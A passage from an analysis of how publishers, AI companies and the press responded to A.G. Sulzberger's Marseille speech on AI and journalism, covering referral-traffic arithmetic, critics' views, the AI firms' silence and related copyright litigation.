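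If so, ChatGPT may still bring in very few subscribers. If Chartbeat's ratio of 500 Google visits to every one from ChatGPT applied to Le Monde, Google would supply about 38 times as many new subscribers, even if ChatGPT's visitors were 13 times as likely to sign up. Le Monde's deal may well bring it more ChatGPT visitors than the average site gets, but Dreyfus would need to publish the totals to show that AI makes up for lost search traffic.

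Some of Colby Hall's criticisms in Mediaite are also relevant, though he was responding to Sulzberger's Stanford talk in January. Hall questioned whether people subscribe to the Times for its news. He also called "coherent" Silicon Valley's opposing view that facts should circulate freely and that new ways of verifying information will emerge that don't depend on expensive newsrooms. This objection still applies because Sulzberger repeated most of his argument in Marseille, but Hall can't be counted as a critic of the eight recommendations.

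Publishers may have disagreed with parts of the speech despite the lack of hostile columns. A company with an OpenAI contract has little to gain from attacking the publisher of the New York Times, and it can disagree more quietly by signing another deal. The people most likely to write about such a speech are those it moved and trade journalists whose readers were in the hall.

### No answer from the AI companies

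Sulzberger expected technology leaders to call his speech anti-AI, but none seems to have done so. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity do not appear to have published any reply, although he criticised all five.

The AI companies may have had good reasons to keep quiet. The Times is suing three of them, and anything their executives said about taking journalism could end up in a court filing. Google and Anthropic had less reason to worry about the Times's lawsuits, but a reply would have drawn attention to the accusation. Reporters also put little visible pressure on the companies. The accounts in Press Gazette, The Media Leader and The Jakarta Post include no comment from any AI company and no note that one declined to comment.

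The speech excited a hall full of publishers, but the technology world may not have noticed it. Someone posted it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it had one point and no comments when another site copied the listing, though that copy may have been made soon after the link went up.

OpenAI and Microsoft have answered the underlying accusation in court. In October the publishers told Judge Stein that the companies wanted a world where they could freely copy entire articles, Law360 reported. After unsealed filings showed what some executives had told colleagues, The Information joked that AI executives worried about their technology wiping out publishers as well as humanity. None of those executives appears to have responded to Sulzberger in similar terms.
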